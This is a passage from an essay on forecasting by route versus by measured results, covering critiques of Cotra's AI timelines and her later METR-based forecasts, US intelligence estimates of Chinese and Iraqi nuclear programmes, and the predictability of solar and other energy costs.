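Alexander thinks Cotra chose the right route and got most of the numbers right. AI improved mainly through larger data centres and better training, the scaling laws mostly held, and no wholly new approach replaced neural networks. He argues that the 2020 forecast would have been remarkably good with the correct growth rates. His main evidence is that when Crox puts Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moves from the early 2040s to about 2030.

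That recalculation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Crox changed more than the growth rates. The new rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the amount of computation required from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32, and without that change the model would not have given a date close to 2030. He based the lower figure on a rough judgement of what existing systems could do. He guessed that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and worked out from that how much more computation was needed.

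It is also too early to say that the anchors were right. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year from 10^23 operations in 2020, it reaches about 10^29 in 2026. That is beyond the median of the lifetime anchor, but AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so Cotra was probably right to give this anchor little weight. Effective compute would reach the short-horizon anchor in about 2029 and the medium-horizon anchor in about 2031. If transformative AI arrives around then, the anchors will look accurate. Until then, they can be compared with current forecasts, but those are mostly opinions.

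Alexander rules out the short-horizon anchor on the grounds that models can already do tasks that take people seconds or even hours. But he seems to confuse the length of a task with Cotra's horizon, which is how long a model waits for feedback in training. A model trained with quick feedback may still learn to do long tasks.

Critics of the post-mortem objected to Alexander's view that no new approach had appeared. Reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement and compute for longer before they answer, brought large gains from about 2024 with a smaller increase in training compute than earlier generations had needed. These critics see reasoning models as the kind of new method that Yudkowsky had warned about. Alexander considers them a real change, but too small to explain an error of twenty years.

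This disagreement is partly about the meaning of "algorithmic progress". If the term covers every useful discovery, no discovery can count against the model, and the forecaster has to predict the pace of future discoveries from that of past ones. Yudkowsky's example from Go was in effect evidence that Cotra's pace was too slow. A threefold gain each year compounds over ten years to a factor of about 59,000, much more than the 8 to 16 that he mocked. So his criticism identified a faulty number in advance, although he thought that no better number could fix the method.

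Averaging the anchors is harder to defend. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that a model using only the human brain and a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date. The extreme anchors are therefore harmless but uninformative. The evolution anchor, for example, includes computation done by the nervous systems of worms, which has little bearing on how much engineers need. The average was reasonable largely because Cotra put the most weight on reasonable anchors.

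A clearer fault is that the forecast's range was too narrow. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI evaluation company Apollo Research, pointed out in 2022 that this was because Cotra had used single values for variables such as the rate of algorithmic progress when she should have used ranges. He also expected faster progress than she did. A wider range would have made 2030 seem much more plausible, though it would not have shown in 2020 that AI was coming early.

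### Cotra's later forecasts

Cotra revised her forecast in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. She moved her median to about 2040 and raised the chance of transformative AI by 2030 to about 15%. The main reason was that she now required less of the model. She had pictured one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, but now thought it might be enough to automate most AI research, since that would quickly lead to the other abilities. Programming also gives quick feedback, so she put more weight on short horizons. She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computing in 2020 as she had assumed, which by itself moves the forecast two or three years earlier.

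She did not simply raise the rate of algorithmic progress, the number that Alexander later singled out. This gives some support to critics who suspect that she would have adjusted something else if her report had produced a very early date. Alexander doubts it, because there was only one suitable study for her to use. There is no good way to settle that question, but her revisions show that a reasonable person could change several inputs and move the date by ten years without dramatic new evidence.

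By 2026 Cotra worked at METR and was forecasting from measured results. In January the best model on METR's software tasks had a time horizon of about five hours. She explains on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. At that rate, they would reach slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 hours because progress might have sped up. In February METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra decided her forecast was much too low. Her new guess was more than 100 hours.

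The estimate that changed her mind was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. But she had other evidence, such as AI agents that had written a web browser and a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. She also suspected that the measure would soon stop being meaningful. Teams can usually divide a month's work into shorter pieces, so a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks may be able to handle much larger projects.

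Cotra also forecast in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By the middle of the year, AI had proved dozens of specialised theorems. When she scored her predictions then, she first thought this one had failed, but later decided the result was more ambiguous. She still underestimated AI after moving from brain comparisons to measured results, although she could now see her mistakes within months.

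In her January list, she also gave a 10% chance that AI would do nearly all AI research by the end of the year. She briefly wondered whether that was too high, but by March she thought it was about right.

### Erdil's case for starting from the brain

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, defended the older approach in March 2025. He accepts that trends in measured performance are often the best guide to tasks AI can already partly do. For tasks it cannot do at all, he recommends starting from the brain and each task's difficulty. He expects these tasks to provide most of AI's future economic value, and so thinks forecasters who look only at present abilities will greatly underestimate that value.

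Erdil's examples are persuasive. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and could not do. It omitted programming, mathematics and answering questions, which were all central nine years later. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% over ten years. He started from the 20% of tasks that language models could affect and assumed that only 23% of those would be worth automating. Erdil calls this a reasonable estimate for slightly better chatbots, but a poor one for whatever AI will exist in ten years.

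Some of Erdil's examples are failures to consider other routes. In 2013 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to be productive only where a programmer could specify rules for every situation. Learning systems proved them wrong. Their mistake was to assume that AI would keep working as it did then, not to extend a measured trend too far. A forecaster who watched test results without that assumption could have avoided the mistake.

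Erdil's own method starts from the human brain, which shows that human intelligence needs no more than about 10^15 operations per second to run, 10^24 operations to train, the data of one lifetime, and a learning algorithm of less than 100 megabytes, since it has to fit in the genome. Developers passed 10^24 training operations around 2023 and have enough data for most tasks, so only the algorithm is missing.

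To estimate when researchers will find it, Erdil treats their work as a search. Evolution cannot have used more than about 10^45 operations, and AI developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 by 2025. He assumes that the search is equally likely to succeed in any order of magnitude between those limits. If developers use a thousand times more by 2030, they cover three more orders of magnitude:

3 / (45 − 30) = 20%, or 3 / (45 − 26) = 16%

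He halves the 20% to account for the chance that the model is wrong, which gives a 10% probability of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true probability is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more computation.

The percentage depends heavily on the upper limit. A limit of 10^41 operations, the median in Cotra's evolution anchor, would raise it from 20% to 27%. Computation used is also an odd measure of researchers' progress, because a good idea may need very little. Yudkowsky's objection applies here too. Nobody can say in 2026 whether 10% was a good estimate, since the period runs to 2030.

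Erdil's prediction about the order of events has done better. He expected AI to match people first at tasks, such as scientific reasoning, for which it has plenty of data and evolution has not given humans especially efficient methods. Seeing and moving are not such tasks. An influential 2023 study had treated the need for scientific skills as a reason to expect a job to resist language models, but Erdil argued that this need made a job more vulnerable to them. In 2026 AI settled famous problems in mathematics while robots still struggled with ordinary housework. Erdil's prediction used the brain as a guide to which tasks are hard and did not require an estimate of its speed.

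### What a forecaster could have measured in 2020

The alternatives to Cotra's method in 2020 were poor. Capability indices did not exist, and scores on individual tests were confusing. By the end of 2019, Google's T5 program was within a point of the human score on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, though it was far below human ability in general. GPT-3's score on MMLU appeared in September 2020, but one score was not enough to establish a trend. The other option was to use experts' impressions of progress, on which Robin Hanson had based his forecast of centuries.

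Extrapolating time horizons would have worked better, but nobody had thought of it in 2020. At one doubling every seven months, a time horizon of five hours in November 2025 corresponds to about half a minute in mid-2020. A month of full-time work is around 167 hours, which is 20,000 times longer and takes 14.3 doublings to reach. The forecast for month-long tasks would therefore have been late 2028, much earlier than Cotra's median.

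But this calculation uses a growth rate measured over the five years that the forecaster was trying to predict. In 2020 the forecaster would have had GPT-2, GPT-3 and little else, and a line through two models is about as reliable as the line through two chess ratings available when Levy made his bet. The forecaster would also have had to choose the length of task that counts as human-level, which is another unknown requirement. Choosing a year of work instead of a month would add about two years to the forecast.

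The two approaches can be combined. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures progress in effective compute, but uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much is needed for an AI that could replace a company's programmers. This bases the requirement on something researchers can measure instead of on the brain. The group must still judge how long a horizon is enough. Alexander reports that it guessed between a few weeks and a few months for AI that could seriously speed up its own development.

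## Nuclear intelligence on China in 1964 and Iraq in 1991

Intelligence agencies also choose between watching a route and watching results when they forecast another country's first nuclear weapon, and that country is usually hiding its work. A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which comes from reactors, or highly enriched uranium, which comes from plants that concentrate a rare form of the metal, uranium-235. Engineers can enrich uranium by filtering a uranium gas through barriers (gaseous diffusion), spinning the gas in centrifuges, or using large magnets (electromagnetic separation).

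### The reactor and the test site

*Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), a joint estimate by the CIA and other US intelligence agencies, gave separate dates for plutonium and weapon-grade uranium. Aerial photographs showed what analysts took for a small plutonium reactor at Baotou (then spelled Pao-t'ou) in Inner Mongolia. If it had started in early 1962 and nothing had gone wrong since, China could test a plutonium device in early 1964. With a normal number of difficulties, the test would come in late 1964 or 1965. Analysts thought a gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou needed at least twice as much floor space to make weapon-grade uranium. They did not expect it to do so before 1966 and thought 1968 or 1969 more likely.

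Analysts therefore watched the reactor at Baotou. Earlier nuclear powers had all used plutonium in their first tests, and the reactor's discovery seemed to confirm that China would do the same (Burr 2014, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*).

A year later the two kinds of evidence conflicted. *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion*, a CIA estimate (SNIE 13-4-64) dated 26 August 1964, reported that new photographs had convinced the agencies that a facility at Lop Nor, in western China, was a nuclear test site. It had a 325-foot tower surrounded by unfinished bunkers, and it could be ready in about two months. But analysts now believed that the Baotou reactor had started only in late 1963 or early 1964. They allowed at least 18 months from then to a test, so the earliest date was mid-1965 unless China had another source of fissile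 material. On balance, they expected no test before the end of 1964.

China would need a tower and instruments to test either kind of bomb, so the readiness of the test site did not depend on the material. The state of the reactor mattered only if the bomb used plutonium.

The analysts wrote that it was "incongruous" to finish a test site without a device nearly ready, but they had a reasonable explanation. China often let the parts of a large programme progress at different rates, and a site as remote as Lop Nor needed an early start. A suspected weapons complex elsewhere already looked larger than China could use. The analysts also admitted there might be a second reactor, since they had photographed only about half of the locations that seemed suitable for one.

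The test site should have changed the analysts' minds more if a country would rarely finish one long before it had a bomb. Suppose they had given a 20% chance that China had enough material from a source they had missed, and that China would have brought the site this far in 80% of cases where it had the material and 20% of cases where it did not. The chance that it had the material then rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16), or 50%. If China would have built so early in only 5% of cases without the material, the chance rises to 80%. The estimate contains no such figures, but its conclusion makes sense only if early building was fairly likely or a missed source was very unlikely.

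### Who expected a test in October

According to Burr's *The United States, China, and the Bomb*, Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, was certain that China would not have built the tower unless a test was close, while the CIA's technical experts were doubtful. Whiting knew no more than they did about how China was making its material. He had also seen a report that the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, had told the president of Mali to expect a test in October. Whiting persuaded the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, to announce on 29 September that China might soon explode a nuclear device.

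The CIA's director, John McCone, also relied on the site. In a *Memorandum for the Record* (1964) dictated the day after the test, he recalled telling eight Western European governments in mid-September to expect an explosion within 30 to 60 days. This contradicted the estimate his agency had submitted three weeks earlier.

| Made in | Forecaster | Main evidence | Date of first test |
|---|---|---|---|
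| July 1963 | US intelligence agencies | Baotou reactor | Early 1964 at the earliest, more likely late 1964 or 1965 |
| August 1964 | US intelligence agencies | Baotou reactor | After the end of 1964 |
| September 1964 | McCone | Test site | Mid-October to mid-November 1964 |
| September 1964 | Whiting | Test tower and Zhou's remark | 1 October 1964 |

China tested its device on 16 October 1964. The forecasts based on the site were clearly better, although some of the evidence for them is weak because Whiting described his reasoning in an interview 32 years later and McCone wrote his account after he knew the result. Rusk, however, made his announcement publicly before the test.

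The 1963 forecast included the right date, but the forecast became less accurate as analysts learned more about the reactor. The assumption about plutonium also affected how they treated other evidence. In September the Soviet ambassador told an American diplomat that China could test at almost any time. According to Burr, CIA analysts answered that the evidence still pointed to a date after 1964, unless China had a reactor they had not discovered.

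Photographs of the test site could not have given much warning, because the tower first appeared in them in April 1964, six months before the explosion. In 1962 or 1963, a government that wanted to predict the test date had to estimate when China would have enough fissile material, which required studying the possible routes to producing it.

### What the debris showed

On 17 October McCone still thought China had used plutonium. He told President Johnson that Baotou and a second suspected reactor, near Yumen, could together have made enough, and that the agency had not expected the Lanzhou plant to operate for another two or three years. The US Air Force then analysed radioactive debris from the explosion and found that the bomb had used uranium.

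Hughes (1964), head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, considered possible sources of the uranium in *The Chinese Test*, a memo to Rusk. The Soviet Union might have supplied it, but China had publicly complained that the Soviets refused to help it build a bomb. China might have had a second enrichment plant that nobody had found. Or Lanzhou might have made the uranium within about a year, which experts considered only just feasible. Hughes added that the plant had looked complete in photographs from September 1963, but analysts had judged that it was not running.

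The agencies' next estimate, the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965), favoured the explanation that Lanzhou had partly enriched the uranium and an electromagnetic plant had finished the job. In fact, Lanzhou had done all the enrichment. *China's HEU and Plutonium Production and Stocks* (Zhang, 2011) reports that it produced its first weapon-grade uranium in January 1964 and enough for the test over the next few months. The Americans had known about the Lanzhou plant since 1959.

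China's first plutonium reactor, near Yumen, did not start until October 1966. Baotou is not one of the two places where Zhang says China made plutonium for weapons, and Atomic-Energy.ru describes it as a reactor fuel factory that did not handle separated plutonium. The analysts had probably based their estimate of the Chinese bomb's date on a reactor that played no part in making it.

The order in which China built its plants depended partly on when Soviet help ended. Soviet engineers were helping with both the uranium and plutonium routes until their government withdrew them in 1960. The National Strategic Research Institute's *China Historical Plutonium Production* explains that the plutonium reactor was then little more than a foundation, so China gave priority to uranium.

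The mistake could have had serious consequences, because American officials had considered attacking China's nuclear facilities. Robert Johnson, who studied the idea for the State Department in April 1964, warned that an attack might miss important installations and fail to prevent a test. Destroying Baotou alone would probably not have stopped the explosion in October.

### A method that experts thought obsolete

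In Iraq, analysts underestimated electromagnetic separation, a method that the United States had used for its first atomic bombs and then abandoned. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay describe what they and other United Nations inspectors found after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had turned to enrichment after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. It explored five methods and made the most progress with the electromagnetic one. Davis and Kay estimate that the whole nuclear programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers, and that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

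The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had inspected declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear site, while Iraqi engineers developed electromagnetic separators there. Even in 1991, the first inspection began with the fuel. Inspectors quickly located most of it and the early signs looked good, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). Most experts who suspected secret enrichment expected centrifuges, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. They had discounted the electromagnetic method as slow and inefficient.

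Export controls had the same gap, because they covered advanced technologies such as centrifuges while the equipment for electromagnetic separation was on general sale to research laboratories. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1991) pointed out that Iraq had gone back to the first enrichment process that worked, which was also the best described in published papers.

Analysts still knew that the method existed. The Americans had wrongly suspected China of using it in 1965, and Hughes had warned that an electromagnetic plant "could go undetected". But by the 1980s, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, intelligence agencies assumed that they would notice such a large and power-hungry plant early. They also judged the method by its performance in the 1940s. Davis and Kay think this was an important part of the error, because modern electronics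 had made the machines more reliable and precise. In terms of a route forecast, analysts had not updated their estimate of how efficiently Iraq could use its inputs.

During the 1991 war, analysts thought that a large complex at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. The first good clue came after an American aircraft diverted from another mission hit its biggest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment, so military planners could tell that the building was important without knowing what it did. Bombers later destroyed the site.

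Inspectors who visited Tarmiya after the war ruled out both guesses. The site's power supply and layout suited electromagnetic separation, and an Iraqi defector said he had worked on a huge project of that kind. In June 1991 an inspection team photographed about a hundred trucks carrying equipment away from a military compound, and someone fired at them. Iraq then admitted to the programme.

The programme was less advanced than one might expect from its size. When the war began, eight of the 70 separators planned for Tarmiya's main building were running, and the plant had produced only about 600 grams of slightly enriched uranium. Davis and Kay did not know whether Iraq could have made all 70 work.

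Forecasting a secret programme is harder than forecasting chess because the people running it can respond to being watched. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had rejected gaseous diffusion partly because buying the equipment might attract attention. Controls on one route can therefore make another more attractive, and a forecaster may mistake inactivity on the first route for a lack of progress.

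Adding electromagnetic equipment to the control list would not have fully solved the problem, because the controls also failed for centrifuges, the route most experts expected. Iraq had bought controlled centrifuge materials and machines from Western suppliers, apparently with little difficulty.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Like other famous failures, these two cases are a biased sample. The approach to Iraq in 2002 had nearly the opposite fault. Davis and Kay ended their 1992 article by predicting that Iraq would probably restart its weapons programme if left alone. They also worried that inspectors had missed a centrifuge plant, because the machines Iraq handed over were cruder than the materials it admitted buying. Inspections stopped in 1998, and Newswise's *How Close Is Iraq to Getting the Bomb* (2002) reports that experts had worried ever since about unresolved questions and Iraq's ability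 to rebuild.

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, partly because they believed it was reviving its nuclear programme, but they found no active programme. Much of the suspicion rested on Iraq's ambitions and its record of deception, which did not depend on which route it might take to a bomb. Iraqi attempts to hide equipment at Tarmiya had been a good clue, but by 2002 Iraq's history of concealment was a poor guide to whether it still had a programme.

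Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, detailed knowledge of one route, centrifuge enrichment, gave a better answer than the CIA's. The CIA argued that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for centrifuges. Enrichment specialists at the US Department of Energy correctly thought that the tubes were more suitable for artillery rockets. IAEA inspectors, who had returned to Iraq in late 2002, also reported before the invasion that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

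This is only partly an argument against measuring results, since suspicion about a government's intentions is not a measurement. Analysts could photograph the tower at Lop Nor, and they had nothing comparable in Iraq. But the experience of 1991 probably made the later error easier to make. Once analysts accept that a country may be using a method they have overlooked, finding nothing on the known routes no longer reassures them, and their suspicion becomes very hard to disprove.

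A wider count suggests that overestimating a weapons programme is a more common mistake than missing one. Koch, in *Weapons grade*, reports a study by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery-Amo of American intelligence on 16 countries thought to have pursued nuclear weapons. The United States overestimated their abilities in nine cases. Montgomery-Amo blames many of the errors on existing policy, which influenced analysts' conclusions.

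American agencies have a better record of judging intentions. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) examines nearly 200 of their assessments, made from 1957 to 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Close to 80% of those Miller could test were correct, and accuracy improved greatly in the 1960s, which he attributes to learning from early failures. In that more accurate decade, the agencies correctly judged that China wanted a bomb but misjudged how it would make one.

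## The falling cost of solar power and other energy technologies

Energy costs offer a much larger sample than the 16 suspected weapons programmes. Researchers have scored thousands of cost forecasts together, including ones that nobody would otherwise remember. The best-known case is solar power. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that one watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars.

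### Wright's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making an aircraft falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. The general form is

cost = a × x^(−b)

where x is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how fast the cost falls. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. After ten doublings, manufacturers have made about a thousand times as many units, and the cost is 0.8^10, or about 11%, of what it was. Solar panels followed roughly this rate for decades.

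Under a generalised version of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, however much anyone produces. This is hard to tell apart from Wright's law because production of an improving technology usually grows exponentially too. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) puts the growth of solar energy at 44% a year over 30 years, a doubling every 1.9 years. If each doubling cut the cost by 20%, the cost would fall by 11% a year, close to the long-run average of about 10%.

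Moore's law and Wright's law would give different forecasts if production stopped growing, and they imply different policies. A government can wait for solar panels to become cheap if Moore's law is right, but if Wright's law is right and production causes the savings, somebody has to buy panels while they are still expensive. Past data can't show which law is right because production has rarely fallen for long.

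Like chess ratings, both laws track results regardless of method, so a forecaster doesn't need to know whether the next saving will come from thinner silicon, better cells or larger factories.

### Models with a floor under the cost

Most of the models that inform climate policy also use Wright's law, but with added limits. An integrated assessment model calculates the cheapest way to meet the world's energy demand, often under a climate target, and many of these models assume perfect foresight. Without limits, the cheapest plan may be to build enormous numbers of solar panels at once, because that makes all later panels cheap. To prevent this, modellers capped how fast solar could grow and set a floor below which its cost could not fall. The cap keeps the cost high even if the floor is never reached, because slower growth means fewer doublings of cumulative production.

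Way and colleagues compared 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams with what happened to the cost of installing solar power between 2010 and 2020.

| | Yearly fall in cost | 2020 cost of a system that cost $100 in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | $77 |
| Most optimistic projection | Less than 6% | More than $54 |
| Actual | 15% | $20 |

None of the projections came close to the actual fall in costs. The teams had published them by 2014, when part of that fall had already happened. Way and colleagues attribute the errors to the limits in the projections, noting that costs repeatedly fell below the assumed floors and that they know of no evidence to justify including floors.

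The comparison is a little unfair to the modellers, who intend their results as projections, not forecasts. Way and colleagues also tested their own method with the real production figures for later years, which a forecaster in 2010 would not have had. However, they cite a 2010 forecast for 2020 that used plain Wright's law and was far more accurate than any of the models' projections.

The limits matter because the same models estimate what it would cost to stop burning fossil fuels. Way and colleagues, who use no floors or caps, find a roughly 80% chance that switching to clean energy by about 2050 would cost less than keeping the current system.

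### Panels of experts

Expert panels often worked through the possible routes one by one. In *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies*, Curtright, Morgan and Keith (2008) asked 18 specialists about 26 kinds of solar cell, including their likely efficiencies and prices under four policies. The answers suggested that some kind of cell would very probably reach $1.20 per watt by 2030. Only seven of the 18 thought there was a better-than-even chance that any would reach $0.30 by then. Solar panels cost less than $1.20 per watt by 2013, and Chinese factories were selling them for about $0.10 by 2024.

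Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, suggested to Quartz that one reason for such caution is that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in costs over ten years. The cost of solar systems fell by that much in the 2010s.

The best direct comparison of experts and trends is *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021). It compares forecasts that experts made in earlier years with actual costs in 2019, and does the same for forecasts that four simple statistical models, based on Wright's or Moore's law, produced from the data available at the time. The six technologies were nuclear electricity, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which split water to make hydrogen (CORDIS, *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*).

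The models' forecasts were better overall than the experts'. Each forecast had a range that was supposed to contain the actual cost 90% of the time, and the models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. The models' central estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods overestimated costs in five of the six cases, so choosing the better method would not have removed the error.

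Six technologies are a small sample, and several benefited from the same climate policies, so the misses were not independent. The forecasts also looked no more than ten years ahead. CMCC, the institute of one of the researchers, reports in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the researchers themselves warned that models may not beat experts in most cases.

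Wind power shows why the warning is sensible. In 2015, wind specialists forecast costs that proved much too high, as the cost of onshore wind power fell by about a third in the next five years. Extrapolating the long-run trend would have done no better, because each doubling of capacity cut costs two to four times as much in those years as before. The cost of offshore wind power had been rising, so a trend line would probably have pointed upwards. The specialists correctly expected the cost to fall, but it fell much further than they forecast.

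It may be better to ask experts to rate how complex a design is and how much it has to be customised. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which researchers use these ratings to find similar technologies and look up how fast their costs fell. In a check on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the forecast ranges overlapped actual costs by 83% to 100%. The researchers ran this check after the costs were known, so it is weaker evidence than a real forecast.

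### How accurate cost trends are

Solar power could be a lucky case, so tests across many technologies matter more. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) gathered costs and production for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each past date, they fitted several formulas to the data available by then and scored their forecasts against later data. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but predicted so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

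A follow-up test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between their forecasts is only weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

Farmer and Lafond worked out how wide the errors should be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year + average yearly change + shock

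A forecast can go wrong because the forecaster has measured the average change badly, or because later shocks push the cost off course. The shocks accumulate, since each year starts from wherever the last one ended. For a forecast τ years ahead that uses m past yearly changes, the variance of the error is roughly proportional to

τ + τ²/m

A ten-year forecast gives 10 + 20 = 30 with five past changes and 10 + 3 = 13 with 33 past changes. The longer record more than halves the variance, but it can't reduce the first term.

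They checked this on 53 technologies with about 6,400 forecasts, each based on only six years of data. The errors grew with time much as predicted, once they allowed for shocks tending to carry over from one year to the next. Up to 11 years ahead, they found no significant bias towards costs that were too high or too low. Further ahead, actual progress was slightly slower than the trends implied. The pessimism of the solar forecasts therefore does not hold for technologies in general.

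With data up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a median price of about $0.15 per watt for solar panels in 2030, with a very wide 95% range of $0.02 to $1.18. They put the chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. In 2024 the Chinese price was about $0.10, already below the 2030 median but well within the range.

The formula also makes the 2008 panel's forecasts look more reasonable. It gives about a 75% chance of a price below $0.30 in 2030, and Farmer and Lafond call the experts' odds "overall comparable" with their own. Farmer and Lafond also had five more years of data than the panel, and prices fell sharply in those years.

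Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that home solar systems would produce electricity for 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. The typical error was a factor of two for 2020 and about five for 2030. Interpolating between those dates gives 3.5 cents for 2025. They said electricity from large plants cost two-thirds as much, which would make it about 2.3 cents. According to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*, large plants averaged 4.4 cents that year. Inflation explains some of the gap, but the forecast now looks rather optimistic.

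Others have continued to err in the opposite direction. pv magazine describes a comparison of 40 studies with 150 scenarios for solar, wind and batteries. A few studies followed the price of large solar systems from 2020 to 2022, but none predicted the plunge in prices when polysilicon, the raw material of most panels, became cheap again after the pandemic.

Two features of this research make trends look more reliable than they are. First, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly improved, including nuclear power. They chose which to drop using the full record, which a forecaster at the start would not have had. Way and colleagues write that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant, so a forecaster must first judge whether a technology is among the minority that improve. Second, much of the evidence comes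 from one group of researchers, since J. Doyne Farmer is an author of both of the largest tests and of the 2022 paper.

### Trends that broke or never started

Nuclear power and solar panels both came into practical use in the late 1950s. Nuclear power grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar power has grown recently. Its cost in the United States still rose by a factor of two or three, although it should have become much cheaper if production alone lowered costs. For several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three, whereas their forecasts of solar costs were too high.

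Stricter safety rules explain part of the increase in nuclear plant costs, and the way companies build the plants probably matters too. A factory can make millions of identical solar panels and change the design every year, while a nuclear plant takes years to build and often has to be adapted to its site. South Korea, which built standard reactors repeatedly, lowered its costs.

What should count as experience isn't always obvious, either. A company might learn from every plant in the world, or only from those of the same design in its own country. *The structure of technological learning* shows that, for electrolysers, such choices can greatly change a forecast even when the percentage cost saving per doubling of experience stays the same.

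Coal power became cheaper for much of the twentieth century as the cost of plants fell, but this trend ended once fuel made up most of the cost of the electricity. The price of coal, after inflation, has gone up and down for about 140 years without a lasting trend. When the improving part of a cost becomes a small share of the total, further improvement barely lowers the total.

The same may be happening to solar power. *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025), by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), reports that the cost of installing solar plants fell by more than 10% in a year, yet the cost of their electricity rose by 0.6%. Financing costs, the amount of sunshine at new sites and the mix of countries offset the saving. In 2025 the cost hardly changed, and TaiyangNews reports that IRENA expects slower declines through 2035. The modellers who set cost floors put them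 far too high, but they may have been right that costs would eventually level off.

Governments can also rely too much on falling costs. Britain buys offshore wind power through auctions in which it sets a maximum price based on cost forecasts. In September 2023, no offshore wind developers bid, because the maximum was too low. Clean Air Task Force (2023) uses the auction as an example of how an inaccurate forecast can hold back the technology being forecast.

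Processor clock speeds are perhaps the clearest example of a trend that did not last. Intel's 8086 chip ran at 5 megahertz in 1978, and the fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. Another twenty years of that growth, 29% a year, would have led to about 600 gigahertz, but Intel's fastest desktop chip in 2024 reached 6.2 gigahertz. Transistors had used proportionally less power as they shrank, but they began to leak too much current, and faster chips would have overheated.

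Manufacturers kept adding transistors and used them to build several processors on each chip. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a forecast of transistor counts based on data up to 2014. Every count from the next four years fell within the forecast's range. Clock speed was only one route to faster computing. Someone who tracked how much computation a dollar could buy would have seen progress continue after 2004, although many existing programs could not use the extra processors.

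### The price of a panel and the price of power

Forecasting with a cost curve for solar panels doesn't require predicting how the panels will be made, but it still commits the forecaster to solar power. Households and factories want electricity when they need it, whatever the source. A broader measure would be the lowest price at which anyone can reliably supply a kilowatt-hour, day and night.

According to pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026), round-the-clock power from solar panels and batteries cost $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour in sunny regions in 2025. Electricity from large solar plants without round-the-clock supply averaged $44 worldwide. The round-the-clock price had been above $100 in 2020, and by 2025 it was competitive with electricity from new coal plants in China, which cost $70 to $85. The figures come from IRENA, which exists to promote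 renewable energy, and the round-the-clock prices apply only to good sites. A forecast that solar electricity would be cheap was not enough to predict when solar power could replace a coal plant, because that also depended on batteries, whose cost has fallen by 93% since 2010.

But the price of electricity would have been a poor guide in 2010. Coal was among the cheapest sources, at about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and its cost had no downward trend. A forecaster who extrapolated from the lowest available price would have predicted little change. Solar power was too expensive to affect that price, so its progress showed only in its own costs.

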